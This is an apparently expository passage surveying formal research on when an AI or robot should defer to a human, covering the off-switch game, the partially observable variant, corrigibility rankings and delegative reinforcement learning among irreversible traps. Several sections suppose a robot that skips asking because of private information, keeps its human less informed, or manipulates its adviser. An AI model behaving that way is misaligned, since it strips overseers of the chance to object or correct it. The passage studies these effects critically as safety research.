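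The box shows why the fallback matters so much. Let *r* be the chance that a perfectly reliable human answers in time, and let *w* be the cost of waiting. If the robot throws the box out when nobody answers, asking is worth 8*r* + 4(1 − *r*) − *w*, which beats acting at once whenever 4*r* is more than *w*. If it leaves the box alone instead, asking is worth 8*r* − *w*, so even with free waiting the human has to answer more than half the time. With the manuscript the order reverses, since acting after silence would be far worse than stopping. (All this assumes that silence reveals nothing about what the human wants.)

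Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between acting and asking with a planned sequence. An assistant might ask its user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting to buy more time, ask again, and then decide for itself. Their model scores each sequence by the expected quality of the decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, the growing harm from delay, and the drawbacks of postponing. The improved assistants made thousands of these choices over several months, and the researchers judged them consistently sensible.

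Users still wanted to overrule the calculation in some cases, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or reserve certain decisions for themselves. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes applying such rules to current AI agents. Under its proposal, agents must also account for uncertainty about whether an action is reversible and whether the human is available, and they should respect the limits users have chosen even as they become more autonomous.

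### Large plans and small steps

A robot can often reduce the human's errors by increasing the burden of asking, or the reverse. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, extend the off-switch game to many rounds and let the robot propose whole plans, including plans that contain further questions. (CIRL is the older name for the assistance game.) They argue that people find a long conditional plan much harder to judge than a single action. If the human's error rate grows with the length of the plan, the robot gains less from asking about longer plans.

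Breaking the plan into steps that are easy to judge and asking about each one would help, but the number of questions then grows with the number of steps. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. In the box example with a 2% chance of −20, each unnecessary question loses 0.6. Over forty such boxes the loss is 24, which is more than the 20 lost by throwing out one box the human wanted.

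Small steps may not be easier to judge. One reader replied to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that a person asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet would have no idea what they were approving. Freedman agreed, and added that finding the right scale for a question is, in general, an unsolved problem. "Make a paperclip" seems natural to a person, but a robot could equally ask about bending a wire or building a factory. The best size is presumably the largest step whose consequences the human can still foresee, which will vary between people.

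A separate difficulty arises in repeated rounds when the human has too few possible answers. Suppose one action is worth −1, another is worth +1, and the game lasts 100 rounds. If the robot proposes the first and the human can reply only "go ahead" or "off", the robot has a reason to stay on after an "off" so that it can propose the second. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which refuses the action without ending the game. If the human still chooses "off", this indicates that no other action is worth proposing, so the robot no longer has that reason to stay on.

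Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that their robots that fail to defer strictly tend to pause or wait for more information, and rarely carry out the action the human has just refused. This pattern comes from a few toy examples, so it is weak evidence about anything larger. Gleave also says he wouldn't want an assistant that asked about every minor action. He would prefer one that asked only when genuinely uncertain, provided that its uncertainty was calibrated, meaning that the things it considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

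### How uncertain should the designer make the robot?

Uncertainty gives a robot its reason to ask, but too much of it can make the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary across customers, and the robot will receive one noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can keep the robot uncertain, and so more inclined to ask, by programming it to treat the signal as less reliable than it is. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened the robot's incentive to ask but lowered its value.

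A robot can lose value by being either overconfident or underconfident about what the human wants. Suppose the true chance that the human is glad to lose the box is 0.8, but an overconfident robot puts it at 0.99, and the human errs one time in ten. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking 8.9, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 4 and asking 6.8, so the robot loses 2.8. Now suppose the true chance is 0.98, an underconfident robot puts it at 0.8, and getting a reliable answer reduces the payoff by 1. The robot asks and loses 0.6. Underconfidence loses less here, but only because there is a single box and a single question.

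Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. A robot has to pick something to propose before the human can approve it. Suppose that exactly one of several boxes is rubbish, that removing it is worth 10, that the robot may propose only one box, and that its evidence points to the right one 80% of the time. If the robot trusts the evidence, a proposal to a reliable human is worth 8 on average. If it ignores the evidence and picks at random, the proposal is worth 5 with two boxes and only 1 with ten. The human's veto prevents harm in every case, but it doesn't identify the box the robot should have proposed. An AI system that writes software or plans a project chooses among far more than ten options, so making it artificially unsure to keep it correctable seems likely to make it much less useful.

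Designers can also make a robot overconfident accidentally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned what a human liked from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, stop or defer. Three versions of the robot tracked their uncertainty with approximations of varying quality and made similar decisions. A fourth kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred.

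A language model can at least produce the probabilities that the rule needs. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two 2025 models list what a user might want, assign probabilities, generate possible answers to a question and estimate how much the answers would improve the final choice. The agent asked only if the estimated improvement exceeded the penalty for asking. It then made the final choice itself rather than deferring to the user. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With the same penalty per question, it asked more questions about a diagnosis worth 10 points than about an animal worth 1.

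The method did less well when the penalty for asking was higher. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash that combined the animal and medical tasks, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that can choose whether to ask should never do worse on average than one that can't ask, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions.

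*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared a rule that approves questions by their estimated value with a simple budget on interruptions, using three GPT models in four domains. The two methods asked at about the same rate, but the rule earned 4.5 points less reward. Among the questions the rule approved, the estimated value had no correlation with the value a judge later assigned. The estimates measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's needs, but some of that uncertainty doesn't affect what the agent should do.

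## What if the robot can see things the human cannot?

So far, every human except Tong's warehouse operator has had all the information about the action that the robot had. Real assistants often have information that their users lack, for example after searching a hard drive or reading a large codebase. A robot with such information can sometimes serve a perfectly rational human better by not asking, even if asking takes no time or effort.

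Garber and colleagues prove this with the partially observable off-switch game. The game starts in a random situation, and the human and the robot each see part of it. The human's preferences can be among the things that only the human sees. The moves are the same as in the original game, and the shared payoff depends on the whole situation and on whether the action goes ahead. They look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

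### The file deletion game

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the human knows which. The robot has some code for the job. It is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0. If it does, the payoff is:

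| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete anything.

Suppose first that the robot always asks. The human learns nothing from the question and has to judge by the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth 3 or −5, an average of −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth −1 or 5, an average of 2, so the human approves. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, the bottom row, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

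These answers are right for modern code, where the human turns down the −5 and accepts the +5, but wrong both times for legacy code, where the human turns down the +3 and accepts the −1. The robot can work this out in advance. When it holds legacy code, asking is worth (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 and running the code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the deference incentive, Δ, is −1.5. When it holds modern code, asking is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, while acting and stopping are both worth 0, so Δ is 2.5.

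The robot should therefore run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The code then runs in every cell except the one worth −5, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of policies.

### Asking as a signal

A human who knows this policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. On version 1.0, they still refuse, but now because running the code would certainly crash the computer, rather than because the average outcome is unfavourable. The inference does not change either answer in this game, but it decides the outcome in others.

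In Tong's warehouse, the operator can't see that the shelf is damaged. Going ahead is worth −840 to her with the damage, but would be worth 430 if the shelf were sound. She thinks there is only a 30% chance of damage, so she expects going ahead to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she treats a request as routine, she will approve it, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably topple into the aisle. The robot knows about the danger and shares her goal, and she would stop it if she knew about the damage too.

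If she understands that the robot asks only about damaged shelves, she can infer from a request that the action is worth −840, and she refuses. Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 on average, compared with never asking, if the robot thinks she is equally likely to mind the damage or not. If the robot also asked about sound shelves, she would go back to valuing the action at its average of 49 and would approve every request. The robot therefore has a reason to limit its questions even if they take none of her time. Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are either explicit warnings or rare enough to serve as warnings.

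### If one side knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the robot knows, there is a best pair of policies in which the robot always asks. They also prove that if the robot knows everything the human knows, there is a best pair in which it never asks. In both cases, the side that knows more can decide alone because the other has no information to add.

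Here, the human "knows everything" if the robot's observation is redundant, meaning that it adds no information about the situation to what the human has already seen. The human doesn't have to see the whole situation, only as much of it as the robot does, so the first result is more general than the original off-switch theorem.

The second result is narrower than it may seem. The human's wishes are part of the situation, so a robot with far better sensors still doesn't meet the condition if it is unsure what the human wants. Suppose a robot has scanned every page in the box of papers but can't tell whether the owner is sentimental about old letters. The robot and the owner each know something the other doesn't. Most realistic cases are probably like this.

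### Telling the human more can make the robot ask less

Between the two extremes, one might expect a robot to ask more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may ask less. In a variant of the file deletion game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
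| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. On version 2.0 they approve, because either type of code is worth 3. On the older versions they refuse, because the average payoff is −0.75 and would still be negative if they knew the type. The robot's best policy is to ask about both types. The code then runs only on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

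Now let the human see the full version number. They should still approve on version 2.0, which leaves four ways to answer on the older versions:

| Human's answers on 1.0 and 1.1 | Robot's best reply | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approve both | Ask about both types | 1/2 |
| Approve 1.0, refuse 1.1 | Ask about A, run B | 5/6 |
| Refuse 1.0, approve 1.1 | Run A, ask about B | 4/3 |
| Refuse both | Ask about both types | 1 |

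The best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and the robot now asks only about type B, which is half as often as before.

The players want the code to run in the set of cells with the highest total, but what they can see limits which sets they can choose. When the human can't tell version 1.0 from 1.1, no pair of policies lets the code run in both +3 cells of the type B column without also letting it run in the −5 cell. Once the human can tell the versions apart, the players can get a higher total by running the code in every cell except the −5.

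To reach that set, the human has to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 1.1. Those answers are right for type B and wrong for type A, where the human would give up 1 and accept −2. If the robot asked about type A, the column would total −2 + 3 = 1. If it runs type A without asking, the column totals 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. So the human's better knowledge makes their answers about type B more useful, but the same answers are now worse than the robot's own judgement about type A.

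A robot that sees more can also need to ask more to get the best expected payoff. In another example, Garber and colleagues describe a robot that can try to fix all the bugs in a human's code. The human is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and there are equally likely to be few, some or many bugs. Fixing them is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. A robot that can count the bugs asks when there are few or some and acts when there are many, for an expected payoff of 11/6. A robot that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few, because when there are more, acting is worth 2 on average, while asking a human who refuses if they are an expert is worth 1.75. Its expected payoff is 5/3. A designer who withholds information from a robot to make it defer more could therefore make it defer less.

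Garber and colleagues show that giving either side more information never lowers the best expected payoff, as long as one could recreate the old observations by adding noise to each side's new observations separately. Without this condition, more information can lower the payoff. Suppose each side sees one of two coins, and an action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. The best expected payoff is 3/4. If instead the human learns only whether the coins match and the robot sees nothing, the two know less between them, but the payoff rises to 1 because the human now knows something neither side could work out alone before.

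### If the robot can explain

In all these examples, the robot could tell the human what it has seen. Garber and colleagues add a round of free messages before anyone acts. If the robot has enough different messages to report everything it might have seen, it can tell the human everything it knows, so there is a best pair of policies in which the robot always asks. In the original file deletion game, the robot only needs to be able to say "this is modern code". The human then approves only matching code, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, better than the 7/4 from acting on legacy code without asking. The human could instead tell the robot the version number and let it decide, which is also worth 2 but involves no deference.

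Allowing more messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but a channel that can't convey everything the sender sees can make the robot defer less. In the example below, adapted from Garber and colleagues, the robot sees X, Y or Z, the human sees a number from 1 to 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
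| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With no messages, the robot should always ask. The human approves only on 4, and the cells in which the action goes ahead add up to 30. If the robot acted on Z without asking, the total would be 29.5.

If the robot has two messages, it can use one for X and the other for Y, and the human can then collect 15 from each column. If the robot also asked about Z, it would have to reuse a message, and the total would be 39. The total is 39.5 if it acts on Z without asking, so it stops asking about Z. With a third message, it can report Z too, and it should go back to asking every time, for a total of 41.5.

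The published table has +1 where this example has +1.5. With +1, always asking does exactly as well as acting on Z once there are two messages, so the example doesn't quite prove the claim. Changing the value to +1.5 fixes this. Garber and colleagues also vary the probability of Z. If Z is very common, one extra message can move the robot from always asking to almost never asking.

If the human can tell the robot everything, the robot never needs to ask, but a more limited message can, surprisingly, make it ask more. In another example, the human can send a single yes-or-no message. Without it, the robot drops several proposals because they might turn out very badly. The message lets the robot tell when some of those proposals are safe enough to put to the human, which raises the expected payoff from 1 to 1.3.

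A narrow channel seems to be the realistic case for a robot that has read thousands of files. The robot could hand over everything it has seen, but communication would still be limited by how much the human can absorb.

### A human who reads nothing into the question

Perhaps the strange results come from assuming that the human makes clever inferences from being asked. To test this, Garber and colleagues consider a human who approves or refuses based only on what they have seen themselves. They argue that this is more realistic for people who haven't agreed on a policy beforehand. This human's answers and the robot's best reply to them are also quick to compute, whereas finding the best pair of policies in general is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

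The effects on deference remain. The humans in the version-number variant and the bug-fixing example already answer as someone who ignored the request would, so both examples still apply unchanged.

What does change is that more information for the human can now lower the payoff. Suppose the human's situation is 1, 2 or 3, the robot's code is type A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely:

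| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human can tell only whether they are in situation 3, they approve in the other two, where the average is 0.25. The robot asks about type A and drops type B, and the expected payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If the human can tell all three apart, they also refuse in situation 2, where the average is −0.5. The robot then asks about both types, the code runs only in situation 1, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. A human who took the request as a sign of type A would have approved in situation 2 and kept the expected payoff at 1/2.

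Garber and colleagues point out that a robot working with a human like this could have an incentive to keep the human less informed, even though its only goal is to benefit them. This seems more troubling than a robot that doesn't ask, because a less informed human is also less able to notice that anything is wrong.

### When less deference should cause concern

This game, like the original, counts going ahead without asking as disabling the off switch. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later model of when an AI should ask and a human should check, interprets the results as showing that private information can make even aligned agents resist shutdown, which is true only in that sense. The results are better evidence about when a robot should ask permission than about whether it would fight someone trying to turn it off.

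One could also object that if the payoff is the human's true reward, the human benefits when the robot skips the question. In the file deletion game, requiring the robot to always ask would reduce the human's expected payoff from 7/4 to 1. Garber and colleagues reply that it is useful to understand what makes an AI avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. They add that the payoff the players maximize may leave out some of what the human cares about, because most mathematical forms of reward can't express every preference a person might have. A policy that maximizes that payoff may then be bad for the human.

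The second reply seems the important one. If the payoff leaves something out, a robot that acts without asking removes the human's chance to object. In these games, the robot acts alone when its information makes the human's answer look unhelpful, and the human often can't check that information, which could be wrong even if the payoff is right. Suppose the robot sometimes mistakes modern code for legacy code and vice versa. With the original payoffs, running what looks like legacy code is still better than asking unless the robot is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. If crashing the computer were worth −100 instead of −5, that limit would drop to about 3%. A robot that overestimated its own accuracy would keep running the code even if its error rate were well above the limit.

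A robot that acts on private information is least worrying when mistakes are small and the human can see the result afterwards. It is more worrying when a mistake would be severe, or when the robot could have explained itself in a sentence and didn't. When such a short explanation is possible, giving it leads to a higher payoff even within the game.

Garber and colleagues say that their model assumes that asking the human carries no penalty, that the human and robot share the same payoff, that they interact for only one round and, in the main results, that the human is rational. It also describes the best possible policies, which a robot trained by an imperfect method may never find. They leave open whether examples like theirs are common in practice. This matters because each of their surprising results shows only that an effect can happen, using numbers they chose to produce it.

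A designer who doesn't trust the payoff could rank deference above it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot five scores, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that in the one-round game this robot always asks, whatever each side has seen and however often the human errs.

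Without messages, such a robot would earn only 1 in the file deletion game. But Nayebi's version allows messages, and the robot still uses the task score to choose between options that are otherwise equal. So it should truthfully tell the human which code it holds, and earn 2.

Nayebi also shows that deferring and doing good are logically independent. A robot can always wait for permission and still do harm on average, if the human approves the wrong things. Nayebi's guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average requires two assumptions. The first is that stopping is not harmful on average, and the second is that the human always refuses when what they have seen and heard makes stopping look better. The operator who treats every request as routine would not meet the second condition, since she ignores what she could learn from the request.

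## How can a robot learn when to ask if one mistake may be fatal?

Most of the robots discussed so far used beliefs they already had to decide whether to ask. A robot that works for months also has to learn, and machines often learn by trying things and repeating whatever works. That method fails if some mistakes are permanent. If a robot tests a cleaning fluid on the only copy of a manuscript, it finds out whether the fluid is safe only after any damage is done.

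*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the problem in its simplest form. A robot can take action *a* or action *b*. In one possible world, *a* earns 1 in every round, while *b* takes the robot to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does next. That state is a trap, meaning the robot can never recover the value it loses there. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. The robot can't tell which world it is in before its first move. If it starts with *a* with probability *p*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in one world and *p* in the other, so in at least one world its expected loss is at least half of what it could have earned.

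Researchers usually measure a learner by its regret, which here is the difference between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the learner earns. They want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. A robot in the trap loses 1 every round, so its average loss never falls.

Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, meaning mistakes the learner can't recover from, or by periodically returning the learner to its starting point. Kosoy points out that learners designed for a wide range of such environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be fine in a simulation, but a robot that flies a spaceship or performs surgery can't learn this way unless it can do so in a simulation that captures everything that matters.

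The robot therefore needs outside knowledge. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) develops learning methods that start with a map of which states each action can lead to from each state. The map shows which moves are irreversible, such as driving down a slope too steep to climb back up. Designers often can't draw this map, but a person who does the job may still know what to do, so the robot could ask them.

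### An adviser who knows the environment and the reward

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kosoy studied a robot that knows neither how the world works nor what the reward is. An adviser knows both, which makes the model a special case of the assistance game. In each round the robot either acts or defers. If it defers, the adviser acts and the robot observes the action. The adviser thus shows the robot what to do, rather than judging its proposal as the human does in the off-switch game.

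The adviser can make mistakes, but serious ones are much rarer than trivial ones. If an action gives up a share ℓ of all future value, the adviser takes it at most e^(−κℓ) times as often as their most likely action. The number κ measures how rational the adviser is, so raising it is like lowering the noise level β of the noisily rational human.

Let H be the robot's planning horizon, roughly the number of rounds that matter to it. Suppose H and κ are both 1,000. A mistake that wastes one round gives up 1/1,000 of the value, so the adviser may make it e^(−1), or 37%, as often as they take the best action. They choose a trap that destroys half the value at most e^(−500) times as often as the best action, which is practically never.

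With such an adviser, always deferring is safe but wasteful. Suppose one action leads to a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. The adviser avoids the trap but often picks the action that earns 0. With the numbers above, a robot that always defers may earn only 73% of what it could. A better robot watches the adviser for a while, then always takes the action the adviser took most often.

Kosoy's robot keeps a list of hypotheses about the world, the reward and the adviser, with a probability for each. In every round, it calculates how much value it expects to lose by taking each action. If the smallest expected loss is below a threshold, it takes that action. Otherwise, it defers to the adviser. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, so that it doesn't keep asking because of a remote possibility.

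The threshold has to balance two kinds of loss. A reader's summary of the proof shows how, by writing the threshold as 1/(κH^(1/x)) and looking for the best *x*:

1. The robot acts in most of the H rounds and expects to lose less than the threshold each time. The total is about H × 1/(κH^(1/x)) = H^(1 − 1/x)/κ.
2. The robot defers only when every action looks too risky, which means that its hypotheses disagree about something important. The adviser's choice must then reduce the robot's uncertainty, by an amount of at least about H^(−2/x). The robot starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, so it defers at most about H^(2/x) times.
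3. Each time it defers, the adviser's own errors lose about 1/κ on average. The total is about H^(2/x)/κ.
4. A high threshold increases the loss from acting, and a low one increases the loss from deferring. The best compromise makes the two exponents equal, so 1 − 1/*x* = 2/*x*, and *x* = 3.

Both losses are then about H^(2/3)/κ. They approach zero over long horizons only if κ grows faster than H^(2/3), so the adviser has to be more careful when there are more rounds. If each reward depends only on the latest action and its result, an adviser can meet this condition just by being sensible about the next reward, because κ then grows in proportion to H. Leaving out constant factors, the robot defers about 100 times in 1,000 rounds, or 10,000 times in a million.

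The robot can still fall into a trap because the adviser makes an error, but the chance of this goes to zero as the horizon grows. This is possible only because Kosoy allows the robot and the adviser to follow different policies for different horizons. If they used the same policies for every horizon, and those policies had any fixed chance of ending in a trap, regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

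Kosoy also allows for corruption, where the adviser stops being a guide to the reward. Someone might sabotage the channel, the robot might manipulate the adviser, or another person might take the adviser's place. The proof assumes that a good policy can avoid corruption for a long time and still obtain almost all the value. It also assumes that the adviser avoids corruption as if the robot would do the worst possible thing from then on. Kosoy considers the second assumption much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs the robot may know enough to notice it and carry on without the adviser.

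The adviser doesn't have to know everything about the environment. If the adviser has only beliefs about it, and the robot's own beliefs treat those as well calibrated, the robot approaches the policy that is best according to the adviser's beliefs. It is hard to see how anyone could guarantee more, because asking won't help when an action is a trap in one possible world and essential in another, and nobody can tell the worlds apart beforehand.

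### When the robot can see the rewards

In a later paper, from 2019, Kosoy let the robot see the rewards, which allowed much weaker assumptions about the adviser. The adviser only has to be "sane", which means that in every state they never take an action that destroys long-term value, and they take an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than some minimum, ε. A sane adviser can still be very bad at the job. If only one of ten safe levers gives a reward, a person who pulls levers at random is sane for any ε below 0.1, but a robot that always defers to them gets, on average, a tenth of the reward it could.

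The robot starts with N hypotheses, all equally likely. Each describes how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of *m* rounds, the robot picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the adviser might take the planned action under all of them, the action counts as safe and the robot takes it.
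3. If the adviser would never take the action under at least one of them, the robot defers.
4. The robot updates its probabilities from the new state and, if it deferred, from the adviser's action.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff, η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that count as safe until the interval ends, and defers when there are none.

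In the world with actions *a* and *b*, the robot needs to ask only once. Suppose it picks the hypothesis that *a* is safe. Under the other hypothesis, *a* is the trap, which a sane adviser would never take, so the robot defers to the adviser. The adviser takes *a*, so the robot can rule out the other hypothesis and take *a* from then on.

Discarding hypotheses lets the robot take calculated risks. Without the cutoff, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could veto an action indefinitely. But the robot might discard the true hypothesis, and this is one of four terms in Kosoy's bound. Up to a constant factor, the share of the total value that the robot loses, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most

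ηN + τ/*m* + √(*m* ln N / (ηH)) + (*m* ln N / (η²H)) × (1/ε + *A*)

The term ηN covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The term τ/*m* covers the inconvenient positions the robot may be in at the end of an interval, where τ measures how bad a non-fatal mistake can be. The square-root term is the reward lost by following wrong hypotheses. The last term comes from deferring, and it grows when the adviser rarely takes the best action (small ε) or when there are many actions (large *A*).

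Short intervals increase the second term, and long ones increase the third and fourth. If η shrinks like H^(−1/4) and *m* grows like H^(1/4), all four terms shrink like H^(−1/4). The total reward lost then grows like H^(3/4), and the number of deferrals like H^(1/4). With a horizon of a million rounds, this suggests a loss of about 3% and about 32 deferrals, ignoring constant factors. The robot probably asks less than in the 2017 model because it can learn from the rewards which safe action is best, so it needs the adviser mainly to learn which actions are safe.

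The constants are large, however. The version of the bound that holds for every hypothesis contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000. Even if every other constant were 1, the horizon would have to exceed 10¹² rounds before the bound ruled out losing everything. The robot may do far better than the bound guarantees, but the theorem mostly shows that learning among traps is possible in principle. It covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to choose the horizon in advance.

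In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the 2017 post that introduced this weaker adviser, Kosoy admits that the condition is still unrealistic for humans. It assumes an adviser who can already avoid every catastrophe, so it doesn't cover using AI to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. *New paper*, a 2019 announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Kosoy was an associate, mentions a variant in which the robot can prevent such catastrophes. It also says that, under the right assumptions, the protection from traps covers tampering with the reward or the advice, and harmful changes the robot might make to itself.

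### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A robot in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice, and nobody can list all the worlds it might be in. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity between situations.

In each round, the robot sees a situation and either acts or asks the adviser, called a mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy and, when asked, shows what that policy prescribes. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The robot tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. It never sees a payoff, because in real life we can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

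The product is a much stricter standard than the average. A robot with a payoff of 0.999 in every round is only 0.001 short of perfect on average, but over 1,000 rounds it has a 63% chance of catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell define regret as the adviser's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the robot's. They want this regret to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. They also want the robot to become self-sufficient, with the share of rounds in which it asks going to zero.

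They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the fraction of the time the robot asks for help goes to zero, then in the worst case its regret goes to 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though an adviser who never fails is available.

The proof splits a line of possible situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 100 questions. The robot asks nothing in at least 99% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average, then after about 495,000 wrong guesses the robot's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about four in a million.

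The possible payoffs in this construction already satisfy a condition that Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization. Let μ(*x*, *y*) be the payoff for taking action *y* in situation *x*, and let π(*x*) be what the adviser would do there. The condition is

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ M × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

for some constant M. If the adviser has shown the robot what to do in situation *x*′, doing the same in a similar situation *x* is almost as safe as asking again. This limits the damage from each wrong guess in the proof, but not the number of wrong guesses.

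The number can be limited only if the adviser's policy belongs to a known set of policies that isn't too varied. One measure of variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which policies in the set can produce every possible pattern of answers. The set of all rules of the form "approve the action if a given measurement is below a certain cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can approve a larger measurement and refuse a smaller one. In the proof above, by contrast, every pattern of answers across the 10,000 sections is possible.

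A small VC dimension is enough only if the situations are fairly spread out. An opponent who can choose them freely could keep picking measurements in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie, and the robot would have to guess every time. To handle such an opponent, the set of policies needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that counts how many mistakes the opponent can force. For the cutoff rules, this dimension is infinite.

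The robot uses a standard learning method called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the adviser. The robot follows a policy chosen at random according to the weights, and asks the adviser in a small random share of rounds to keep the weights up to date. It also asks whenever it intends to take an action that the adviser has not shown it in a similar situation.

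Hedge limits how often the robot departs from the adviser's policy, and the similarity check limits the harm from each departure. Suppose one number describes each situation, and there are a million rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the robot makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, so the total risk is at most about 1%. It asks about 100,000 times, or in 10% of rounds. Both percentages approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

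### Earning a reward among traps

A robot that only avoids catastrophe might achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a robot that also has to earn rewards, in a world where its actions determine which states it can reach later. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, which is much like Kosoy's pair of worlds, one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the robot can't tell which is which.

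Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues define regret by starting the adviser and the robot in the same place, letting them follow their own paths, and comparing their total rewards. Some earlier work compared a learner only with the best it could still do from wherever it had ended up. Under that definition, a robot in Hell counts as a success because all its remaining actions are equally good.

The algorithm is nearly the same: the robot uses a learner in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones. The new part is a proof that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment of the earlier kind also earns almost as much as the adviser. Suppose that, over a run of T rounds, the robot's departures from the adviser's policy change the odds of its next state by at most δ in total. Then in any round, the robot's chance of being in a good state is at most δ lower than the adviser's.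 If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robot loses at most δ per round by being in worse states, or Tδ altogether. Its worse actions in those states add at most another δ. Since δ goes to zero as T grows, so does the average loss per round.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a state. The exponent is always below 1, so both averages go to zero, but they can do so very slowly. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

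| Numbers needed to describe a state | Share of rounds with a question, after a million rounds | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The robot has to ask about every region of the state space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with *n*. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so a robot that relied on this guarantee would essentially always ask. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the robot a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask about the whole space. This seems necessary for any practical use.

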